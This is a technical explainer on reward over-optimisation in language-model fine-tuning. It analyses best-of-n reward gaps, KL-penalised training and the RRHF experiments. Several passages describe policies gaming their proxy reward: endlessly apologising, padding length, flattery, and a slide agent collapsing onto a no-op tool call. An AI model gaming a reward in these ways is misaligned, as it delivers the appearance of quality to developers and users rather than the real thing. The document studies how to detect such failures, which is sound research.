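# Best-response reward and average candidate reward as signs of over-optimisation in fine-tuning

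## The two rewards and why their difference is watched

Reward-driven fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers use it to improve the model's answers without writing better ones themselves. The model generates responses, an automatic scorer rates each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training software often logs both the score of the best of several responses to the same prompt and the average score of all of them. The difference between the two changes over a run, and people interpret these changes in contradictory ways.

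### From prompt to reward to update

The score often comes from a reward model, which learns from human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. The reward model, often a language model refitted to output a single number, learns to predict their picks. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

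$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

A response whose reward is one point higher than another's has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of these predictions, so a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

The score can also come from a program that runs code against tests, or from a second language model that checks the answer against a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer to that specific prompt should contain. Whatever its source, the automatic score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for true quality. Estimating true quality requires people, correctness checks or a stronger scorer.

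Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For each prompt, the policy samples n responses, called the candidate set, and the proxy scores them all. In rejection sampling, developers typically keep the top response to each prompt and fine-tune the policy on it, as they would on a human-written example. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses the whole set, making responses that score above the set's mean more likely and the rest less likely. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's. They also periodically save a checkpoint and test it on held-out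 prompts, which are not used in training.

Best-of-n selection follows the same steps but stops before updating the model. The system samples n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

### Two rewards and two differences

Take M prompts with n candidates each, and let $r_{ij}$ be the proxy reward of candidate j for prompt i. The best-response reward B and the average candidate reward A are

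$$B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_j r_{ij}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{ij}.$$

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 3.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6. The best-response reward is 3.1, and the average candidate reward is 6.0 / 4 = 1.5. With more prompts, both figures are averaged over the prompts. Lambert gives a made-up table of five prompts with four responses each, in which the top scores for each prompt average 0.76 and all twenty scores average 0.51.

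The within-checkpoint gap is B − A, with both terms measured at the same checkpoint on the same prompts. It is 1.6 for the single prompt and 0.25 for Lambert's table. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when all the candidates for each prompt score the same.

The training-best shortfall is the best-response reward of the candidates used in training minus the average reward the trained model earns on held-out prompts. It is easy to confuse with the within-checkpoint gap, which also subtracts an average from a best. If the training candidates had a best-response reward of 3.1 and the trained model averages 2.6 on held-out prompts, the shortfall is 0.5. If the same trained model has a best-response reward of 2.9 when sampled four times per held-out prompt, its within-checkpoint gap is 0.3. The shortfall measures how close a single response from the trained model comes, on average,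 to what used to take the best of four, while the gap measures how much the model's responses to the same prompt still differ.

The shortfall also compares rewards from two different sets of prompts, so it can be negative if the held-out prompts happen to be easier. Some of the training candidates may not come from the policy. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an early source of these statistics, mixed the model's own samples with responses from the dataset.

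The metrics that training software logs are another source of confusion. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average reward and the average standard deviation within each candidate set, which is the within-prompt spread. Trinity-RFT, another training framework, can report mean@k and best@k on held-out tasks, which correspond roughly to A and B. During training it also logs a "max", which is easily mistaken for the best-response reward but is the highest per-task average in the batch. In the worked example in Trinity-RFT's *Monitor Metrics Reference*, three tasks have averages of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.90, so the logged max is 0.90, while the best-response reward for the same runs would be 0.92.

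Best@k can understate the top score, depending on how it is calculated. Trinity-RFT's *Source code for trinity.utils.metrics* estimates it by drawing k scores at random with replacement, repeating this a thousand times, and averaging the maxima. With four candidates, a draw of four misses the top score about 32% of the time. For the four scores above, this lowers best@4 from 3.1 to about 2.5 and the gap from 1.6 to about 1.0, without any change in the model.

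### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

Over-optimisation occurs when further training or selection raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned this and kept apologising, and the run collapsed. Lambert mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than plain ones, and policies that repeat rare tokens because of a numerical quirk in the reward model.

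Overfitting is a different failure from over-optimisation. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so its accuracy rises on the training data and falls on held-out data. Both curves measure the same task, and the developer can see them diverge. In over-optimisation, as Lambert draws the distinction, the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right measure.

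Held-out prompts don't protect against that. A policy that has learned to apologise will do so on new prompts as readily as on old ones, and because the same reward model scores both, the held-out reward goes up along with the training reward.

A separate scorer helps more. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and built one reward model for training and another for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. But two reward models built from one dataset probably share its annotators' biases, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments as well.

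Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured over-optimisation as the difference between proxy scores and the scores of a "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. Computing this proxy–true difference requires a second scorer. The within-checkpoint gap and the training-best shortfall are different measures that need only the proxy, so they are easy to log but subject to every error the proxy makes.

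### The case for watching the gap

The argument for treating the gap as a warning starts with the fact that each proxy score is part true quality and part error, so picking the highest of n scores partly selects for error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item and pays too much. With more candidates, the top candidate's proxy score is more likely to be too high. Khattar and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, make the same point about models that control robots.

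Training then concentrates on these responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known solution to fine-tuning with a KL penalty, in which the trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the factor for a response that scores 1.0 is about 150 times the factor for one that scores 0.5. Reward errors near the top of the scale therefore affect the trained policy far more than errors near the bottom, which have almost no effect.

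Zhang and colleagues also computed what happens when the proxy ranks one slice of the responses backwards. With the top slice reversed, results could look acceptable while the policy stayed close to the starting model, but the win rate collapsed as the policy moved further away. A proxy that correctly ranked only a small top portion, such as 10%, and misgraded everything else gave results close to the ideal curve at moderate KL divergence.

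Suppose a policy begins producing an exploit. Ordinary responses have an average reward of 1.5 and the best of eight averages 3.0, so the gap starts at 1.5. The exploit scores 8 and appears in one response out of twenty, so about a third of the candidate sets contain at least one. The average candidate reward rises only from 1.5 to 1.8, while the best-response reward rises from 3.0 to 4.7. The gap nearly doubles, to 2.9, while 95% of the responses are still ordinary. A developer who reads the top-ranked responses at this point may catch the exploit before it becomes more common.

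*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a similar comparison, but of texts instead of numbers. A language model reads candidate sets from training and looks for serious flaws that appear in the higher-scored responses but not in the lower-scored ones. The procedure then turns those flaws into penalties.

### Other readings of the same gap

Once 95% of responses use the invented exploit, the best-response reward is about 8.0 and the average about 7.7. The gap has shrunk to 0.3, far smaller than before over-optimisation began, even though over-optimisation is now nearly complete. Real policies also settle into exploits like this. The slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* (2026) earned its top rewards from a tool call that changed nothing, and collapsed into using only that tool.

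A narrow gap can equally mean that the policy has improved. If every response is now as good as the one in eight that used to be best, the average has caught up with the best, and Yuan and colleagues did find a smaller spread of rewards in their better models. The gap may also be narrow because the rewards cannot rise any further. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), written for the training of image-generating models, treats a declining within-prompt spread as an early warning of saturation. When every score in a set is equal, GRPO gets no learning signal from that set.

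Candidates can also score alike because they have lost variety. In one case from *REI* (2026), which trains models to propose ideas for changing code, three reinforcement learning methods each produced eight candidates, all of them about attention, a component of the network. The right answer was to change the optimiser. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) tracks max@k, the expected best reward among k samples. Longer training kept improving the reward of a single sample, but max@128 got worse on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. The decline was less pronounced on a second set, LiveCodeBench.

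A wide gap between the two rewards may mean that the model has room to improve. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta plotted the maximum and median reward among N samples and interpreted the difference as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response. They also noted that the difference grows with N, because the maximum rises while the median stays constant, so gaps from candidate sets of different sizes are not comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb. If a model solves 20% of problems in one attempt and 80% in at least one of 64, reinforcement learning should bring strong gains; if the second figure is less than one and a half times the first, developers should improve the supervised training data before starting reinforcement learning.

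*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) proves that, for a small enough update, training on a judge's preferences improves true quality by about half the step size times the gain from letting that judge choose the better of two samples. The gain is measured as the rise in true quality over a single sample.

The rule of thumb is about correct answers and the proof is about true quality, but the Llama 2 curves plot proxy reward. If the proxy ranks the candidates properly, the top response is better than the rest and the policy can learn from it. But the same gap of 1.6 can appear when the ranking within each set is noise, which leaves the policy nothing to learn. Lambert suggests checking this directly by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the top-ranked responses and another on randomly chosen ones, then comparing their accuracy. If the first copy is not more accurate, the reward model or the sampled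 responses are giving no useful signal.

That check needs a measure of accuracy from outside the proxy, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why. The paper considers a verifier, an automatic checker, that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. Imagine two worlds with the same verifier, one where every response it accepts is correct and another where some are wrong. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so training takes the same course, and the records of samples, rewards and gradients have the same distribution. Any alarm based on those records would go off equally often in both worlds. This includes an alarm based on the within-checkpoint gap, which is computed only from those records.

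The proof treats every pattern of correctness that fits the verifier's labels as possible, but developers usually know more than that. A developer who reads ten top-ranked responses and finds that all ten are apologies has learned something that the rewards did not show. Whether a change in the gap between the two rewards is a good cue to read such responses is an empirical question.

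## What the gap can and cannot show mathematically

Before interpreting a change in the gap, a developer needs to know how large a gap ordinary variation among responses would produce. The developer can calculate this with elementary probability, and can also use it to show that two scorers can produce the same gap even when one picks much better responses than the other.

### The size of the gap for normal scores

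Suppose the proxy rewards for one prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the within-prompt spread. Each reward equals μ + σz, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The response with the highest z also has the highest reward, so the best reward is μ plus σ times the highest z. The average candidate reward has an expected value of μ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

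$$E[B-A] = \sigma\, e_n, \qquad e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. The integral covers the cases in which one of the n draws equals z and the other n − 1 are lower. The factor $e_n$ is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.42 for 8, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32.

A developer who moves from 8 candidates to 32 will therefore see the gap grow by about 45%, even if the model doesn't change. With many prompts, σ becomes the average of the within-prompt spreads. If the scores are normally distributed and n is fixed, the gap gives no information beyond the within-prompt spread, which most training software already logs.

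The gap adds information beyond the spread only when the scores are not normally distributed. The four scores from the earlier example (3.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6) have a spread of about 1.12. Normally distributed scores with that spread would have an average gap of about 1.15, but the actual gap is 1.6. This means little for one prompt, but the same excess over thousands of prompts would point to a long upper tail.

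Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, give a bound that doesn't need normality. Their method is repeated rejection sampling, and they wanted to know how much a larger candidate set could help. If all rewards lie within a range of width W, then

$$E[B-A] \le W\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log n}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that, for any t > 0, the exponential of t times the highest reward is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each reward. By Hoeffding's lemma, the expected value of each term in the sum is at most $e^{t\mu + t^2W^2/8}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the gap is at most $(\log n)/t + tW^2/8$, and choosing the t that minimises this expression gives the bound.

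The square root of log n grows slowly, so Dong and colleagues concluded that the benefit of more candidates diminishes quickly, and they preferred to repeat the procedure with a moderate n. The bound is nearly useless for checking an actual gap, because once n reaches 8 it exceeds W, the full range of the rewards, and no gap can be larger than W.

### Estimating the gap for other values of n

A developer can put gaps from candidate sets of different sizes on the same footing. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n reward for every n up to the size of the pool. Sort the N scores in the pool from lowest to highest, as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(N)}$. Then

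$$\hat{B}_n = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{n}}\sum_{i=n}^{N}\binom{i-1}{n-1}\,r_{(i)}.$$

This formula averages the highest score over every possible subset of n responses. The i-th lowest score is the highest in a subset when the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it, and the binomial coefficient counts those subsets. Because no subset contains the same response twice, the formula avoids the downward bias that sampling with replacement introduces into best@k.

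Expected best-of-n reward has no unbiased estimate when n is larger than N, the number of responses sampled per prompt. Suppose rewards are pass/fail and each response passes independently with probability p. The chance that at least one of n responses passes is $1-(1-p)^n$, a polynomial of degree n in p. The expected value of any statistic computed from N responses is a polynomial of degree at most N, so it can't equal that chance for every p when n is larger than N. A developer with 16 responses per prompt therefore can't get an unbiased best-of-64 estimate without assuming something about the shape of the reward distribution.

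The same weights work when one scorer ranks the responses and another measures their quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this version, which it credits to Nakano and colleagues (2021). The proxy ranks the responses, and the sum uses the true quality of the i-th response instead of its proxy score. Suppose the four responses with proxy scores of 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.1 have true qualities of 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 1.0.

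| n | Best-of-n proxy reward | Gap | True quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

True quality peaks at n = 2 and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation by selection, and only the last column shows it.

Some scorers give the same response different scores on different occasions, as a language model judge may do. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that reusing the scores that picked the winner can overstate the winner's expected reward. For eight equally good responses and a judge whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected gap is 0.5 × 1.42 = 0.71. If the judge scores each winner again, the new scores on average equal the mean of the set.

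Shah and Li prove that one fresh score of the winner is enough for an unbiased evaluation. The fresh score removes only the random part of the judge's error, so a judge that consistently overrates apologies will still overrate them.

### How much of the gap is true quality

Write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, r = q + e, with q and e normal and independent of each other. If a response scores one point above average, how much better is it likely to be? *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the answer:

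$$E[q \mid r] = E[q] + \rho\,(r - E[r]), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Here ρ is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from true quality. A high score reflects quality and error in proportion to how much each varies, so the expected gain in true quality from best-of-n selection is ρ times the proxy gap.

If true quality and the error each have a variance of 0.5, the proxy variance is 1. With n = 16, the gap is then 1.77, and half of it, 0.88, is a gain in true quality.

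Two other scorers both have a proxy variance of 0.5, so each has a spread of 0.71 and a gap of 1.25. With the first, true quality accounts for 0.05 of the variance and error for 0.45. With the second, these figures are swapped. The true gain is therefore 0.12 with the first scorer and 1.12 with the second. The entire distribution of proxy rewards is the same for both, so no statistic computed from those rewards can be used to distinguish the good scorer from the bad one.

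Even the bad scorer does not cause over-optimisation in the sense of falling true quality. Ninety per cent of its gap is error, but each extra candidate still raises true quality slightly because ρ is positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that independent normal noise predicts that true reward always rises with proxy reward, so such noise alone cannot explain why its measured curves turned down.

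*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model and calls the ratio of expected true reward to expected proxy reward the "degree of overoptimization". This name can mislead, because a higher ratio is better, and true quality may never decline even when the ratio is 0.1.

One way to get a decline is to drop the assumption that errors are independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) does this for normal variables. The true share becomes

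$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,e)}.$$

The paper stresses positive covariance, which increases the error's share of the proxy. With the good scorer above, a covariance of 0.1 would reduce the true share from 90% to 79%. Negative covariance can be worse, because it can make ρ negative. The last row of the table describes such a scorer, which could be a reward model that gives a bonus for sounding confident when the weakest answers tend to sound the most confident.

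| Var(q) | Var(e) | Cov(q, e) | Gap at n = 16 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

With this scorer, selection makes the responses worse from the second candidate onwards. The gap is again 1.25.

### Rescaling the proxy

The size of the gap also depends on the scale of the proxy, which doesn't affect which response scores highest. For example, the scores 3.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 have a gap of 1.6. Doubling them raises the gap to 3.2, while applying the logistic function, which maps every score into the range from 0 to 1, reduces it to 0.18. Any strictly increasing function keeps the first response on top, so a model fine-tuned only on the top response to each prompt would receive the same training data in all three cases. Dong and colleagues list this among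 the advantages of ranking, since it makes their method less sensitive to the reward scale.

The direction of the gap's trend can also depend on the scale, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by choosing one scale and watching the trend. Suppose that at a later checkpoint the four responses score 6.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0. The raw gap has widened from 1.6 to 2.25, but after the logistic function is applied to the scores, the gap has narrowed from 0.18 to 0.02. Two developers with the same model and the same ranking would therefore log opposite trends if one used the raw scores and the other used the transformed scores.

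Some reward scales are less arbitrary than others. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption, a response whose reward is 1.6 higher than another's has a predicted 83% chance of winning a comparison between them. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the rewards, not just their order. These are reasons to keep the scale fixed during a run, but the predicted preferences may still be wrong.

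Proxy scores alone, then, cannot identify over-optimisation, just as the proof about verifiers by Moya and colleagues implies.

### Why training narrows the gap

A developer who accepts all this might still hope that the gap behaves differently in healthy and unhealthy runs. The mathematics of fine-tuning with a KL penalty gives little support for that hope. In symbols, the ideal solution described earlier is

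$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}}{Z(b)}, \qquad Z(b) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and b is the reciprocal of the penalty strength, so a larger b means more optimisation. Differentiating Z brings down a factor of r, so the average reward of this policy is A(b) = Z′(b)/Z(b). Differentiating again gives

$$A'(b) = \frac{Z''(b)}{Z(b)} - \left(\frac{Z'(b)}{Z(b)}\right)^2 = E_b[r^2] - E_b[r]^2 = \mathrm{Var}_b(r).$$

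As b increases, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the policy's current responses. *DreOPD* (2026) derives this for flow-matching models, which are common in image generation. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) adds that the KL divergence from the starting model grows at b times the same variance. Once every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the variance is zero, so raising b changes neither the average nor the policy.

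If the rewards have an upper limit, the average can't rise past it, so the variances added up over all values of b can't exceed the distance from the initial average to that limit. The variance therefore can't stay above any fixed positive level indefinitely. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), as b grows, the policy approaches one that gives only the highest-reward responses, whether the reward is the true one or a proxy. In that limit, the best and average rewards are equal, so the gap is zero. This holds however accurate the proxy is, so the gap closes whether the policy is approaching perfect answers or a perfect exploit.

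The gap need not shrink from the start. Return to the invented exploit that scores 8, and for simplicity let every ordinary response score exactly 1.5. If a share p of the responses contains the exploit, the gap for eight candidates is

$$6.5\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^8-p\bigr].$$

The gap rises to a peak of about 4.2, when 26% of responses contain the exploit, and then falls. But the formula doesn't depend on the high-scoring response being an exploit. If the model had found a much better way to answer the question, and the proxy had rightly scored it 8, the curve would be the same.

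For exactly normal rewards there is no narrowing at all. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) uses the fact that log Z is then a quadratic function of b:

$$\log Z(b) = b\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\sigma^2.$$

For normally distributed rewards, the first derivative of the log normalising constant with respect to b is the new mean, μ + bσ², and the second is the variance, which stays at σ². The distribution moves up without changing shape, and with σ = 1 and n = 16 the gap is 1.77 at every b. Real rewards cannot behave like this indefinitely, because a model has a highest-scoring response and a normal distribution has no upper limit. Still, the gap can stay constant through a long stretch of optimisation, and the results can be very different. For the two scorers with a gap of 1.25, raising b from 0 to 2 raises the average proxy reward by 1.0, but true quality rises by 0.1 with the bad scorer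 and by 0.9 with the good one.

The gap changes slightly differently when the model is trained on its top-ranked responses. If the model learns to imitate its best-of-4 selection perfectly in each round, a single response from the new model scores as well on the proxy, on average, as the best of four from the old one, and the best of four new responses scores as well as the best of 16 old ones. If the original model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gap starts at 1.03 and falls to 1.77 − 1.03 = 0.74 after one round and to about 0.58 after two, again regardless of how accurate the proxy is.

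The derivation does show where over-optimisation would begin. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends it to the average of any quantity, not just the reward. For true quality q the result is

$$\frac{d}{db}E_b[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_b(q, r).$$

The proxy average can never fall as b increases, because its rate of change is a variance, which is never negative. True quality can fall, because its rate of change is a covariance, which can be negative. It starts to fall at the point where, among the responses the policy now gives, the higher-scoring ones tend to be worse.

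*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a way this could happen. Suppose longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, so the model learned to reward length. While the policy's answers are short, quality and reward rise together. Once most answers exceed the useful length, longer ones still get higher rewards but are no better, or even worse. The covariance between reward and quality can therefore change sign without a visible change in the variance of the reward.

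*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also uses covariances to calculate how much true reward a developer loses by aligning a model to the proxy instead of the true reward. It finds that the influence of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

### Quality at the top of the ranking

Since selection depends only on the order of the scores, a theory of when it fails should depend only on the order too. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, develop one, building on work by Khalaf and colleagues. They replace each proxy score with its quantile u, the fraction of the model's responses to that prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at quantile u. The highest of n quantiles lies below u with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the expected true quality of the selected response is

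$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As n grows, the weight $nu^{n-1}$ concentrates near u = 1. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of responses about half the time. A scorer can therefore rank responses well overall and still fail at selection if its mistakes are at the very top.

Replacing Q(u) with u in the integral gives n/(n + 1). So if a developer converts scores to quantiles at each checkpoint, the expected gap is n/(n + 1) − 1/2 for any model and any scorer that produces no ties. For n = 16, this is about 0.44. The ordinary gap therefore carries information only about the spacing of the scores, which does not affect which response wins.

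Suppose true quality equals u up to the 95th percentile, but the top 5% of responses are worthless exploits. A random response has an average quality of 0.45. Selection raises average quality to 0.62 at n = 4, but then it falls to 0.56 at n = 8 and 0.39 at n = 16, which is worse than choosing at random.

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n quality can decline as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. An extra candidate changes the selection only when it beats the current winner, and it then replaces the quality at one quantile with the quality at a higher one. If Q never decreases, this replacement can't lower quality on average. More generally, the curve of $V_n$ has no more turning points than Q.

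This qualifies an earlier theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, which states that true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. That is guaranteed only if Q itself has at most one turning point. Suppose responses have a quality of 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of reward and again in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-n quality rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50, and rises again to 0.99 by n = 5,000.

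When true quality has upper and lower limits and the errors are independent of it, whether Q turns down depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and a correct response gets one extra point before the error is added. A response with a very high score could be correct with a large error, or incorrect with an error one point larger. The table gives the odds that it is correct for three error distributions: a standard normal, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are much more common.

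| Errors | Score of 3 | Score of 6 | Score of 20 | Share correct as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 to 1 | 245 to 1 | about 300 million to 1 | 100% |
| Laplace | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Student-t | 2.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 50% |

Under normal errors, an extra point of error becomes less likely as the score rises, so extreme scores are strong evidence of quality. Best-of-n quality keeps improving towards the maximum as n grows, though very slowly. Under Laplace errors, an extra point is always 2.7 times less likely, and quality levels off. Under heavy-tailed errors, a very large error is almost as likely as one a point smaller, so the highest scores contain almost no information about quality, and the selected response is eventually no better than a random one. If selection helps at all before then, quality must peak at some finite n.

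For the Student-t case in the table, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11. With one degree of freedom, where the tails are even heavier, the best n is 5. Tripling the size of the errors changed neither value.

Errors may also be larger for some responses than for others. If the errors remain normal but have a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect responses and 1 for correct ones, correct responses still score a point higher on average. But the probability that a response is correct falls from 67% at a score of 2 to 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. The group with larger errors supplies nearly all the extreme scores, whatever its average. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, with normal errors whose size depends on true quality, best-of-n quality approaches the level at which the errors are largest. Enough selection will therefore pick the worst responses if the scorer is least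 reliable on them.

They recommend plotting how quickly the number of incorrect responses falls at the highest scores to find out which of these cases applies. This requires knowing which responses are incorrect. Their experiments on existing pools of responses found few failures, all in code generation. But they prove that no test with a limited number of candidates can rule out a decline when more are used. For example, a defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change best-of-16 quality by at most 1.6% of its range, because the best-scoring of 16 responses seldom falls in that top 0.1%.

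Training can move a model much further up the ranking than a single round of best-of-16 selection. If a model learned to imitate best-of-16 selection perfectly in each of three rounds, its typical response would match the best of 4,096 from the original model, and 98% of its responses would come from the original's top 0.1%. No real training run imitates its selections perfectly, but a scorer that looks safe for choosing among 16 responses may still be unsafe to train on.

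## The RRHF experiments: training on ranked responses

The mathematics does not determine how the two rewards behave in real training. The clearest published figures come from RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback"), a fine-tuning method that Yuan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They designed it as a simpler alternative to PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. RRHF needs one or two models in memory, compared with four for PPO.

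RRHF is now mostly of historical interest. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used it as a baseline for newer methods. A Mistral model trained with RRHF won 11.6% of length-adjusted comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. The same model won 15.1% when trained instead with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, and 21.5% with SimPO. But the RRHF paper reports the candidates' average reward, their best reward and the trained model's test reward side by side, which few later papers do.

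### How RRHF trains a model

The main experiments use two models with 7 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompts come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of conversations, which pairs each prompt with one response that people preferred and one that they rejected. The reward model, trained on the same data, agrees with people's choices in about 68% of test comparisons.

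For each prompt, the starting model generates four responses by diverse beam search, which builds several responses in parallel and penalises similarity between them. These four and the two responses from the dataset make up the six candidates, which the reward model scores before training starts.

Training then tries to make the policy's own probabilities agree with the reward model's ranking. The policy's score for response i is its log probability divided by its length in tokens:

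$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log P_\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

Without the division, long responses would get low scores merely for being long, because each extra token lowers the total. The ranking loss adds up a penalty for every pair that the policy has in the wrong order:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j).$$

Suppose one response has a reward of 3.1 and another has 1.4, but the policy gives them scores of −1.6 and −1.2. These scores correspond to typical token probabilities of about 20% and 30%. The penalty is 0.4. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one until the order is right and the penalty is zero.

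The penalty would also be 0.4 if the rewards were 1.5 and 1.4. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) contrasts this with later methods, which push harder on pairs whose rewards are further apart. Because RRHF's penalty doesn't depend on how far apart the rewards are, the size of the gap between best and average reward has no direct effect on training.

The second part of the loss is ordinary imitation of the response with the highest reward. Yuan and colleagues add the two parts with equal weight, and found that multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 made the results worse. Dropping it also hurt. In one Alpaca experiment, the test reward was −1.03 with both parts and −1.14 with imitation alone, compared with −1.18 before training. (Rewards on this scale are mostly negative, and higher is still better.)

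### Learning from the best of six

After training, a single response from the model scored on average almost as well as the best response in each candidate set. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF in effect learns from best-of-n selection. *BOND* (2024) later trained a policy explicitly to match the distribution that best-of-n selection produces.

The table shows four of the RRHF experiments that used a single round of training. The candidate gap uses the same subtraction as the within-checkpoint gap, but some of the candidates may come from the dataset.

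| Starting model | Candidates per prompt | Average candidate reward | Best-response reward | Candidate gap | Test reward | Training-best shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2 from the dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | 0.22 | −1.31 | 0.03 |
| Alpaca | 4 of its own | −1.21 | −1.02 | 0.19 | −1.08 | 0.06 |
| Alpaca | all 6 | −1.30 | −0.95 | 0.35 | −1.02 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA | all 6 | −2.18 | −1.27 | 0.91 | −1.34 | 0.07 |

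Across all ten single-round experiments with the full loss, the candidate gap ranged from 0.19 to 1.00, while the shortfall stayed between −0.01 and 0.08. So the best-response reward predicted the test reward well, and the gap was little help in predicting the shortfall.

LLaMA's gap of 0.91 is large mainly because LLaMA was a weak starting model whose responses scored well below the dataset's. The dataset responses average −1.50, so LLaMA's own four must average about −2.52 for the overall average to be −2.18. LLaMA's responses were almost never the best, since adding them to the dataset responses raised the best-response reward only from −1.28 to −1.27.

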